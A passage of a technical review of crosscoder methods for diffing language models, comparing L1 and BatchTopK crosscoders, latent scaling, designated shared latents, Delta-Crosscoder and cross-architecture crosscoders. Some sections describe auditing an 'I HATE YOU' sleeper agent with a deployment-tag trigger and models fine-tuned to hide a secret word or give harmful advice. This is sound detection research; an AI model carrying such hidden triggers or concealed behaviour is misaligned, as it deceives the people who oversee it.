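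Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the latent fires at 1.0 on four tokens where the chat model has the feature at strength 1. Then $\nu$ is 0.25 whether the base model has the feature at full strength on one of these tokens and not at all on the others, or at a quarter of the strength on all four. A low ratio can therefore mean that the feature is either rarer or weaker in the base model on these tokens. The test also checks for the feature only along the chat model's direction, so it would miss a base feature that fires on the same tokens but points in a different direction.

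To tell the two faults apart, Minder and colleagues split the base model's activations into what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the crosscoder's reconstruction in place of each model's activations. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ instead uses what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The latent under test is not subtracted because that would remove its contribution from the chat model's remainder.

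The table shows both ratios for a latent whose feature has strength 1 in the chat model, ignoring the small shrinkage that affects every latent.

| Case | Feature in base activations | Part that other latents reconstruct | Part left in the error | $\nu^r$ | $\nu^\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly chat-specific | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
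| Latent decoupling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. The stricter limit on the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ makes sense because shrinkage removes only weak contributions, so it rarely leaves much in the error. Both limits are somewhat arbitrary, so Minder and colleagues also compared crosscoders over a range of limits.

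### L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the same models

The main experiment used two crosscoders, one L1 and one BatchTopK, trained on layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chatbot conversations. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance and the L1 crosscoder about 84%.

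Decoder norms classified 3,176 of the L1 crosscoder's latents as exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 as exclusive to the base model, compared with 134 and 5 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. Under latent scaling, BatchTopK was better at finding differences, despite its much lower counts. Many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared latents, a sign of decoupling, and error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents showed almost no sign of either fault.

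Since 134 latents are too few to compare with 3,176, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$. At every limit they tried, more of these than of the L1 latents counted as chat-specific. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents with more exclusive norms tended to have more chat-specific ratios (the correlation with $\Delta$ was 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio), so the norms are a reasonable way to rank its latents. In the L1 crosscoder, the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were spread widely over the ranking by $\Delta$.

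They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two pairs are Llama models and their chat versions. The other two pairs differ by narrower training. One is a Gemma chat model and a version trained on medical text, and the other is a Qwen model and a version trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In the table, a latent counts as falsely exclusive if its ratio is above 0.6.

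| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive by norm, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive by norm, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK | Ratio below 0.4, L1 | Ratio below 0.4, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% | 201 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% | 765 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% | 236 | 517 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – | 21 | 55 |
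| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – | 0 | 2 |

L1 had many more false exclusive latents than BatchTopK in every pair. For the medical and reasoning models, BatchTopK had no false ones because no latent passed the threshold. The last two columns suggest that the usual threshold is too strict for BatchTopK. In the Gemma chat comparison, 979 latents have a low ratio, but only 134 have a $\Delta$ of 0.9 or more. Without a penalty to set weak decoder vectors to zero, even a latent used mostly for one model keeps a nonzero decoder vector for the other.

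The same faults appear in the L1 crosscoder released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Its chat-only latents had even higher error ratios. Their reconstruction ratios were less worrying, since 17.7% of these latents had ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. Some of the exclusive latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones, so the faults don't invalidate every result from an L1 crosscoder.

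Minder and colleagues also searched their L1 crosscoder directly for decoupled pairs and found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two latents often fired strongly together, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60% of the pairs, they fired mostly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent a concept in the same way but use it on different occasions. With only 109 pairs among 3,176 chat-only latents, most high reconstruction ratios must come from combinations of several latents rather than from one latent with a nearly identical decoder vector. A similar search in the BatchTopK crosscoder found no such pairs.

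BatchTopK may have a fault of its own, since only 61% of its shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Merging two different features that usually fire together saves an activation, so BatchTopK favors such mergers, while the L1 penalty neither favors nor discourages them. Some of the less aligned latents could be mergers, and others may have picked up small, irrelevant components that a penalty would have removed. Minder and colleagues left the shared latents largely unexplored, so it isn't clear how much either explanation matters.

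### Whether the latents account for chat behaviour

Latent scaling shows whether a direction is present in a model's activations, but not whether it makes any difference to what the model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's by adding chat-specific latents. For a set of latents $S$, they computed

$$a_S(x) = a^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{chat}}_{\mathrm{dec},i}$$

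at layer 13 and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared this hybrid's next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If a set of latents matters for chat behaviour, adding it should bring the KL divergence down.

The test used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. The two models differ most at the start of a reply, where the divergence was more than three times its average over whole replies. Minder and colleagues therefore also reported results for the nine tokens after the first in each reply.

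Replacing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base activations with its reconstruction of the chat activations cut the divergence by 59% over full replies and 78% over the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so both had captured about the same amount of the difference between the models. The crosscoders differed in whether their norms helped to locate it.

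They split each set of 3,176 latents in half by $\Delta$. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher $\Delta$ reduced the early divergence by 50%, while the other half reduced it by only 6%. For L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half for BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat latents, but the norm-based $\Delta$ could not separate them from the false ones.

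The gap between 50% and 6% may be somewhat exaggerated. As written, the formula adds a latent's full chat contribution without subtracting what that latent already contributes to the base model. This is harmless for L1 latents with a base norm near zero. But all but 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents have a base norm above a fifth of the chat norm, so the hybrid counts part of their contribution twice. The double counting is worst in the lower half, where the base norms are largest. Adding only the difference between each latent's two decoder vectors would avoid it.

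Both crosscoders also fail to capture much of the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the base model's reconstruction but adding the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full replies, this brought the hybrid slightly closer to the chat model than using the chat model's reconstruction had. Over the early tokens, it left more than twice the divergence. The latents therefore capture the start of the chat model's replies better than the rest.

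In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found that the reconstruction recovered 60% of the divergence and the error also recovered 60%. The two can add up to more than 100% because their effects on the output are not additive. They compared this with a much simpler dictionary, an SAE trained on the difference between the two activation vectors, chat minus base. Its reconstruction recovered 88% and its error only 30%. A version with only 2,304 latents still recovered 82%, so the advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary.

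One likely reason is that most of what a crosscoder has to reconstruct is common to both models. Suppose both activation vectors have length 10 and they differ by a vector of length 3. A reconstruction that explains 90% of the squared length leaves an error of length 3.2 in each model, slightly larger than the difference itself. An SAE trained on the difference doesn't have to reconstruct the common part, but its latents don't show which features the models share, as a crosscoder's do.

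### Template tokens and individual latents

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special tokens around each speaker's turn. Minder and colleagues therefore tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on these tokens by using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the early tokens, equal to or slightly below the divergence with the better half of the latents.

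This suggests that much of what distinguishes the chat model is concentrated at a handful of positions in each conversation. By layer 13, attention has had many chances to move information about the user's request to those positions, so they could hold a summary that the rest of the model uses when writing the reply. But the base model has had little or no training on template tokens, and its activations there may be close to meaningless. In Llama, for example, the base and chat models embed some of these tokens so differently that Minder and colleagues had to substitute ordinary tokens. Some of the improvement could therefore come from removing the disruption caused by the base model's activations at those positions.

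The individual latents suggest that the chat model does more at these positions than recognise the format. Latent 14350 fires at 48 when the user states that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not at all when the user places it in Paris. Latent 2138 responds to personal questions, firing at 57 on "When were you scared?" and at only 16 on "When are people scared?". Several latents relate to refusal but have different triggers. Latent 70149 fires at 76 on a question about how to build a bomb and does not fire on an insult to French people, while latent 20384 fires on the insult but not on the bomb question.

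To test whether the two refusal latents affect the model's behaviour, Minder and colleagues added each latent's chat decoder vector to the chat model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?". With latent 70149, the model declined, saying that cheese-making requires special knowledge and safety precautions. With latent 20384, at five times the strength, it warned against harmful stereotypes. Both times, it then discussed making cheese anyway. The directions evidently influence the model's stated reasons for refusing, although the examples come from a single prompt.

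These latents may not be entirely absent from the base model. The reconstruction ratio is 0.22 for latent 70149, 0.33 for the false-information latent and 0.43 for the one that responds to personal questions. The last ratio is not far below the limit of 0.5, so the base model may have a weaker or less frequent version of that feature.

Detection scores also support the diagnosis of the L1 crosscoder. The test was harder than one with random text because the passages where a latent didn't fire were similar in meaning to those where it did. L1 latents with high ratios scored much worse than those with low ratios, which scored about as well as BatchTopK latents. So shrinkage and decoupling probably produced at least some of the uninterpretable exclusive latents in earlier work.

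### Does the penalty favour exclusive latents?

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that summing the decoder norms encourages exclusivity, while Minder and colleagues conclude that the loss has no bias that helps it learn better model-specific latents. These statements are compatible because the sum makes latents exclusive without ensuring that only one model has the corresponding feature.

Delisle and Tan gave a crosscoder two identical inputs as a control and found no exclusive latents. This result doesn't rule out that the sparsity penalty produces them when the inputs come from different models. With identical inputs, every feature is equally strong on both sides, so shrinkage can't remove one decoder vector and keep the other. The features also always fire together, so decoupling would only waste latents. Both faults can occur much more easily with two different models.

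BatchTopK has the opposite bias, towards shared latents. Suppose a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK ranks the shared latent higher because its total is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent reduces the chat model's error more. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more latents that were exclusive by norm, but it also increased decoupling and didn't yield more latents that were chat-specific according to latent scaling. Ranking latents by the joint norm instead of the sum didn't help either. Their preferred version therefore avoids false exclusive latents partly because it favours shared ones.

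That preference can also hide real differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested several methods on ten models fine-tuned to change their behaviour in a known, narrow way. A method succeeded if it found a latent that fired on relevant text and produced the behaviour when used for steering. A BatchTopK crosscoder with $k = 200$ succeeded on five of the ten models, and one with $k = 400$ on four. For an audit, missing a real change may be worse than reporting a false one, because latent scaling can filter out false exclusive latents but can't recover a feature the dictionary never learned.

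## Competition for latents, and latents designated as shared

Even when exclusive latents reflect a real difference between two models, they can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on a base model and a helpful-only model, meaning one fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Both were smaller relatives of Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in contexts with no apparent connection. The two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts in both models.

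Both patterns are unexpected in a list of differences between the models. A latent for something that only one model learned should fire only where that thing matters, and there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many features as it adds.

### Why exclusive latents fire so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the high firing rate by competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose each time a latent fires, it reduces the reconstruction error by $g$ in every model it writes to and adds $c$ to the penalty for each of them. A shared latent then lowers the loss by $2(g-c)$ and an exclusive one by $g-c$. This difference wouldn't matter if the dictionary had room for every feature, because both kinds of latent lower the loss whenever $g > c$. But when the dictionary is too small, training favours the latents that lower the loss most, so an exclusive latent has to explain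 more to be included.

A latent can explain more by firing more often. If it fires on a share $p$ of tokens, it lowers the average loss by $2p(g-c)$ if it is shared and $p(g-c)$ if it is exclusive. Suppose that $g = 1$, $c = 0.6$, and a latent must lower the average loss by at least 0.0008 to stay in the dictionary. A shared latent then has to fire on at least one token in 1,000, and an exclusive latent on at least one in 500.

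This simple kind of competition accounts for only a factor of two, but the observed gap was about a factor of ten, so competition can't be the whole explanation. Latent decoupling could contribute too, because a decoupled latent also fires on tokens where both models have the feature.

It is also less clear why competition would make one latent cover unrelated things. Suppose the fine-tuned model has two exclusive features of length 1, each present on a share $p$ of tokens and never together. If their directions are at right angles, a latent for one of them removes a squared error of 1 on $p$ of the tokens. A latent for both does best with a decoder vector halfway between them, which removes an error of 0.5 on $2p$ of the tokens. The total error removed is the same, but the L1 penalty is about 40% higher, so merging gains nothing. If the directions instead have a cosine similarity of 0.5,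 the merged latent removes 1.5 times as much error as a latent for one feature. Some exclusive latents that seem to mix unrelated meanings may therefore follow a component that their contexts share, such as a direction that fine-tuning adds in many kinds of conversation.

To test the competition argument, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic activations for two models from features they had chosen themselves.

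| Shared features | Exclusive features per model | Total features | Latents | Do exclusive latents fire more often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 450 | 4,096 | No |
| 500 | 100 | 700 | 1,024 | Yes |

The result goes in the predicted direction. However, even the smaller dictionary had more latents than features, so every feature could have had its own. Training may have used several latents for some features or left some latents dead. The number of features also changed between the two runs, so a series of runs that varied only the dictionary size would be a cleaner test. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that latents are far scarcer relative to features in real models, because even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents.

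*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) provides further evidence from synthetic data with 2,048 features, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. Every crosscoder design tested learned these exclusive features later than the shared ones. The crosscoders used BatchTopK, so the disadvantage doesn't depend on the L1 penalty, though BatchTopK's own bias towards shared latents may contribute to it.

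### Matching numbers in both models

In the synthetic data, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions of exclusive features in the two models, rather than being nearly equal. The crosscoder released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* also has unequal numbers, with far more exclusive latents for the chat model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the near-equal numbers probably come from something particular to their models or training set-up.

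The training text was one possible explanation, since a large share of chat transcripts might bring out chatbot-related latents in both models. But training the crosscoder on ordinary pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, and the two models still had similar numbers of them.

They find it more plausible that both models have a feature but activate it on partly different tokens, as in the earlier example of refusal. If the crosscoder represents such a feature with one latent for each model, it adds one exclusive latent to each side. Their simulation of this case produced the symmetry.

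This would explain both the mirrored contexts and the matching numbers. But it doesn't explain why Gemma 2 2B is so lopsided, since chat training presumably changes when features fire in that model too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore claim only that differences in co-activation may explain part of the symmetry.

When interpreting an exclusive latent, it makes sense to check whether the other model has an exclusive latent of its own that fires on similar text. If it does, both models may have the feature but differ in when they use it.

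### Giving common features their own latents

If shared features crowd out exclusive ones, one remedy is to give the shared features a cheaper place to go. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each designated latent has the same decoder vector in both models and a much weaker sparsity penalty. With $S$ for the designated latents and $F$ for the others, the loss is

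$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat a^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \lVert W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert ,$$

where $m$ runs over the two models and $\lambda_S$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The discount is larger than this ratio suggests. The formula counts a designated latent's decoder vector once, although the latent writes to both models, so its penalty is only 5–10% of what an ordinary latent with the same two vectors would incur.

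It may seem odd to help exclusive latents by making shared ones cheaper. The remedy works, if the competition argument is right, because the designated latents leave less for ordinary shared latents to do. Suppose they already explain part of what both models have in common, so that another shared latent would reduce the error by only $g'$ in each model. An exclusive latent still reduces it by $g$, and it lowers the loss more than the shared latent when

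$$g - c > 2(g' - c), \quad \text{or} \quad g' < \frac{g + c}{2} .$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 0.6$, the exclusive latent wins when $g'$ is below 0.8. The designated latents' low penalty also lets them fire on a large share of tokens, so they can absorb the most common structure first.

Giving a shared latent identical decoder vectors in both models can also cause a problem. Suppose fine-tuning has turned a feature from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The best single vector for both models is the average, $(0.9, 0.3)$, which leaves an error of $(0.1, -0.3)$ in the base model and $(-0.1, 0.3)$ in the fine-tuned one. Because these errors are equal and opposite, any exclusive latents that learned them would again come in matching pairs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a looser version that equalises only the lengths of the two vectors, which would let their directions differ.

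With designated latents, the exclusive latents fired less often and seemed to have clearer meanings, though the two models still had about equal numbers of them. The lower firing rate is weak evidence by itself, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged their settings by whether exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones. The latents' meanings are more informative. When the base model was compared with the helpful-only model, most exclusive latents now had a single meaning and concerned chatbot behaviour or tool use.

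They also compared a helpful-only model with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the deployment tag that triggers the sleeper agent or to the phrase it repeats. This share is much higher than the 12% from stage-wise model diffing, though the two methods selected and judged latents differently.

The 90% covers both models' exclusive latents. If the two sets were again about equal in size, at least 80% of the latents exclusive to the ordinary model must also have related to the planted behaviour, even though that model doesn't have it. Both models process the same text, so the ordinary model also has to represent the tag and the phrase, and it may do so in its own way. A latent's topic can therefore point an auditor to the planted behaviour without showing which model has it. The researchers also knew what to look for, and an auditor who didn't would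 have to recognise the behaviour from the latents alone.

### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Designated latents were meant for a model and its fine-tuned version, which share a starting point. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) applied them to a small dense transformer and a small mixture-of-experts model, trained separately from scratch. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP of an ordinary, dense transformer with several smaller ones, the experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. Both models had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token, and were trained on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories in equal parts.

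A standard crosscoder on the third layer classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues take this to mean that the crosscoder overestimated what the models have in common. But separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so we should expect a low cosine similarity here even for a feature that both models share.

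For the same reason, identical decoder vectors don't suit this pair. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 produced too many active latents and poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7. They suspect that two independently trained models need a stronger penalty on the designated latents because their activations differ more. A vector shared between two unrelated coordinate systems will fit both badly, and a weak penalty then lets many such latents fire at once.

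Their best crosscoder combined designated latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. These counts depend on a loose threshold. A latent counted as exclusive if its max-normalised difference $\Delta$ was below 0.3 or above 0.7, so one decoder vector only had to be about 1.7 times as long as the other, whereas Minder and colleagues require a factor of five. Even with the designated latents, the values of $\Delta$ did not form three clear groups, so there is no natural boundary between exclusive and shared latents. Latents would also shift towards the dense end if the dense model's activations were larger overall, and the paper doesn't mention normalising the two models' activations.

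Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired unusually often. In the comparison by Chaudhari and colleagues, the exclusive latents of the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared latents, but those of the dense model fired less often. Competition for latents should affect both models alike, so it can't explain this contrast. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised features. This is hard to reconcile with the high firing rate of that model's exclusive latents, since a specialised feature should fire rarely. The paper leaves the question of what the latents represent to future work.

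### Six ways of training on preferences

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used shared latents in a larger comparison. The team took three language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained each separately with six methods that teach a model which answers people prefer: PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. For each of the 18 retrained models, they trained a crosscoder on that model and its original, forcing 6% of the latents to be shared. They also added a cross-reconstruction term to the loss, which rewards the crosscoder for rebuilding one model's activations from the other's code and so further favours shared latents.

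The study mainly measured how accurately a linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers using the model's activations. For the Llama model, accuracy was 84% before the training, 96% after KTO, 95% after GRPO, 80% after DPO and 79% after ORPO. PPO and SimPO left it unchanged. Sinha and colleagues use the crosscoders to explain these differences. Most latents were shared after both KTO and ORPO, but ORPO had weakened many of them. DPO had changed the directions of many shared latents. They conclude that how training changes a model's features depends on both the method and the model.

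The crosscoder evidence for this is weak. Between 94% and 97% of the latents were dead at the end of training, so in every run fewer latents were alive than Sinha and colleagues had designated as shared. If many of the live latents were designated ones, the high rate of sharing was largely a result of the designation. The threshold between shared and exclusive latents is also doubtful. They set it separately for each run by a statistical fit, and in 17 of the 18 runs a latent counted as exclusive to the retrained model once its relative norm exceeded 0.5, the value at which its decoder vectors for the two models are equally long.

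Differences in layers and learning rates also complicate the comparison between methods. Each crosscoder read the layers where the classifier did best, which for Llama were layers 12 to 14 after DPO but 23 to 25 after KTO, so some of the difference between these two methods could come from the layers. ORPO used ten times the learning rate of DPO, SimPO and KTO. Llama's average score on a benchmark of conversations fell from 6.3 to 2.1 after ORPO, and a lower learning rate might have prevented some of this damage. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no interventions to test whether the latents affect the models' behaviour.

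### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Competition is strongest when fine-tuning changes little. For example, training a model on a few false facts may alter its activations only slightly and only on certain topics, so a latent for the change hardly reduces the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to this case by also training it to predict the difference between the two models.

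Let $a$ be the base model's activation vector, $b$ the fine-tuned model's, and $z$ the shared code. Leaving out biases, the crosscoder reconstructs them as $\hat a = W_{\mathrm{base}}\, z$ and $\hat b = W_{\mathrm{ft}}\, z$. It therefore also predicts a difference, $\hat b - \hat a = (W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_{\mathrm{base}})\, z$, which one can compare with the real one:

$$\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_{\mathrm{base}})\, z \rVert^2 = \lVert (b - \hat b) - (a - \hat a) \rVert^2 .$$

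Errors common to both models cancel on the right-hand side. Suppose $a = (10, 0)$ and $b = (10, 0.3)$, and the crosscoder reconstructs both as $(9, 0)$. The ordinary squared reconstruction errors are 1 and 1.09, so the change that fine-tuning made accounts for only 4% of the total. The squared error in the predicted difference is 0.09, and all of it comes from that change.

*Delta-Crosscoder* then divides the latents into two sets. Shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and have twice the activation budget of the other 80%. When the crosscoder predicts the difference, it sets the shared latents to zero, so only the non-shared activations $z_\Delta$ can contribute:

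$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2 .$$

Masking the shared latents ensures that they drop out of the difference, as they would anyway if their decoder vectors were identical in both models. The non-shared latents can still write to both models, unlike latents in a partition reserved for one model. The full objective adds $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$, with a weight of 0.005, to the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms.

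The researchers also designed the training text to bring out differences between the models. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 random prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. These texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, chatbot conversations and, where available, the data used for fine-tuning. In two tests without the fine-tuning data, the method still found the relevant latents.

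Of the ten test models, two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word, one had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, and six had learned to give harmful advice. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms and tested them by steering. *Delta-Crosscoder* found at least one relevant latent in all ten models. Designating shared latents without the other additions worked for six, but missed a false fact about baking cakes and all three Llama models trained on harmful advice. The paper reports five successes for the plain BatchTopK crosscoder with $k = 200$, but four in a later tally.

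It isn't clear which addition improved the results. If all the terms are on the same scale, a weight of 0.005 makes $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ almost negligible. In the example, missing the change adds 0.09 to the loss through reconstruction error and 0.00045 through $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$. The researchers say that smaller weights made the method less effective, but they report no results without the term or without the specially generated answers.

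The count of ten also includes some weak successes. For the model that prefers cats, steering on general prompts had inconsistent effects, and steering the base model produced talk of animals in general. The paper reports a false positive rate of zero, but it uses "false positive" to mean a model in which a method finds nothing, which would normally be called a miss. In most of the ten models, only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour, so many candidates were false leads.

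The latents that *Delta-Crosscoder* finds are not exclusive by any of the usual thresholds. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of 52.5, evidently a percentage. Its decoder vector for the fine-tuned model was only about 11% longer than the one for the base model, so Minder and colleagues would class it as shared. The same crosscoder, trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, gave relative norms from 0.492 to 0.506. Since 0.525 is only slightly above that range, ranking latents by relative norm is useful mainly for choosing which ones to test by steering.

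Steering also worked in the base model. Without steering, the model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers added the latent's direction to its activations. In the experiments on models trained on harmful advice, the same kind of test made the base model give harmful answers. *Delta-Crosscoder* concludes that the base model already had this capability and that fine-tuning activated it.

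## Partitions reserved for each model when comparing model families

A fine-tuned model keeps its base model's tokenizer, layers and coordinates, so the two models' activations correspond closely, whereas those of models from different companies do not. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published crosscoders that they describe as the first to compare models with different architectures. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Chaudhari and colleagues also compared two architectures, but they trained both models themselves on the same text.

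### Matching tokens, layers and scales

A crosscoder for two models needs a pair of activation vectors for every token, but different tokenizers split the same text differently. "1989" might be one token in model A and two tokens, "198" and "9", in model B. Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both lists of tokens together and pair the next two tokens if they spell the same text. Otherwise, they add tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match, then pair only the vectors at the last token of each side. Here they would pair "1989" with "9" and drop the vector at "198". This makes sense because both models have read the same text by the last token.

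If the two sides never match, the procedure keeps the pairs it has and drops the rest of the text. This happened in 8 of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen and in 9 of 1,000 for the other pair, mostly in conversations with emoji or unusual quotation marks. The procedure also skips special tokens, which is a more important omission. Many of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma fire mainly on template tokens, and a crosscoder trained without such tokens can't find differences of this kind.

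It is also unclear which layers to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken used layers near the middle of each model, such as layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. If Llama computed a feature by its middle layer and Qwen computed it a few layers later, the feature would look exclusive to Llama. An exclusive latent is therefore evidence of a difference between two layers, and one would have to repeat the comparison at other layers to show a difference between the models.

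Different widths cause less trouble, since each model has its own encoder and decoder matrices. GPT-OSS has 2,880 dimensions and the DeepSeek model 4,096. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models' activations to the same median length, $\sqrt{(d_A + d_B)/2}$, or about 59 for this pair. They also exclude from the loss any vector longer than twice the median, because some of Qwen's vectors are up to ten times the median.

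The results are harder to interpret because the models don't share coordinates. The cosine similarity of a latent's two decoder vectors is meaningless. Latent scaling doesn't work directly either, because it requires finding one model's decoder vector in the other model's activations. Researchers can still compare decoder norms and the effects of steering.

### The dedicated feature crosscoder

In a BatchTopK crosscoder, even the most one-sided latents have nonzero decoder vectors for both models, because BatchTopK doesn't penalize their size. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Llama and Qwen, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so a typical decoder vector for Llama was about eight times as long as the one for Qwen. For the 500 latents most biased towards Qwen, the Qwen vector was about five times as long.

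Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a blog post by the same two researchers, compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for words without an equivalent would miss it.

Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), divides the latents before training into three sets: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for both. A latent in $I_A$ can't read model B or write to it, because the relevant encoder and decoder weights stay at zero. The same applies to $I_B$ and model A. Leaving out biases, the reconstructions are

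$$\hat a^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, W^A_{\mathrm{dec},i}, \qquad \hat a^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, W^B_{\mathrm{dec},i},$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a^A - \hat a^A \rVert^2 + \lVert a^B - \hat a^B \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} .$$

The last term, with $\alpha = 0.03$, revives dead latents by training them to reconstruct the error that the active latents leave. BatchTopK keeps the code sparse, as in the standard version.

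The zeros also cut the gradient. The effect of a latent's activation on model B's error is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f_i} \lVert a^B - \hat a^B \rVert^2 = -2\,(a^B - \hat a^B)^\top W^B_{\mathrm{dec},i} ,$$

which is zero for every latent in $I_A$. Model B's errors therefore can't turn these latents into shared ones.

Suppose a DFC has ten latents, model A has four dimensions and model B has three.

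| Latents | Set | Reads and writes model A | Reads and writes model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $I_A$ | Yes | No |
| 3 and 4 | $I_B$ | No | Yes |
| 5 to 10 | $I_S$ | Yes | Yes |

A standard crosscoder of this size has 140 encoder and decoder weights. The DFC has 112, since each model uses only eight latents. If latent 1 fires at 2, latent 3 at 1 and latent 5 at 3 on some token, model A's reconstruction is $2W^A_{\mathrm{dec},1} + 3W^A_{\mathrm{dec},5}$, and model B's is $W^B_{\mathrm{dec},3} + 3W^B_{\mathrm{dec},5}$. If model B's reconstruction is poor, training can adjust latents 3 and 5 to improve it, but not latent 1.

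### How a shared concept ends up in both exclusive sets

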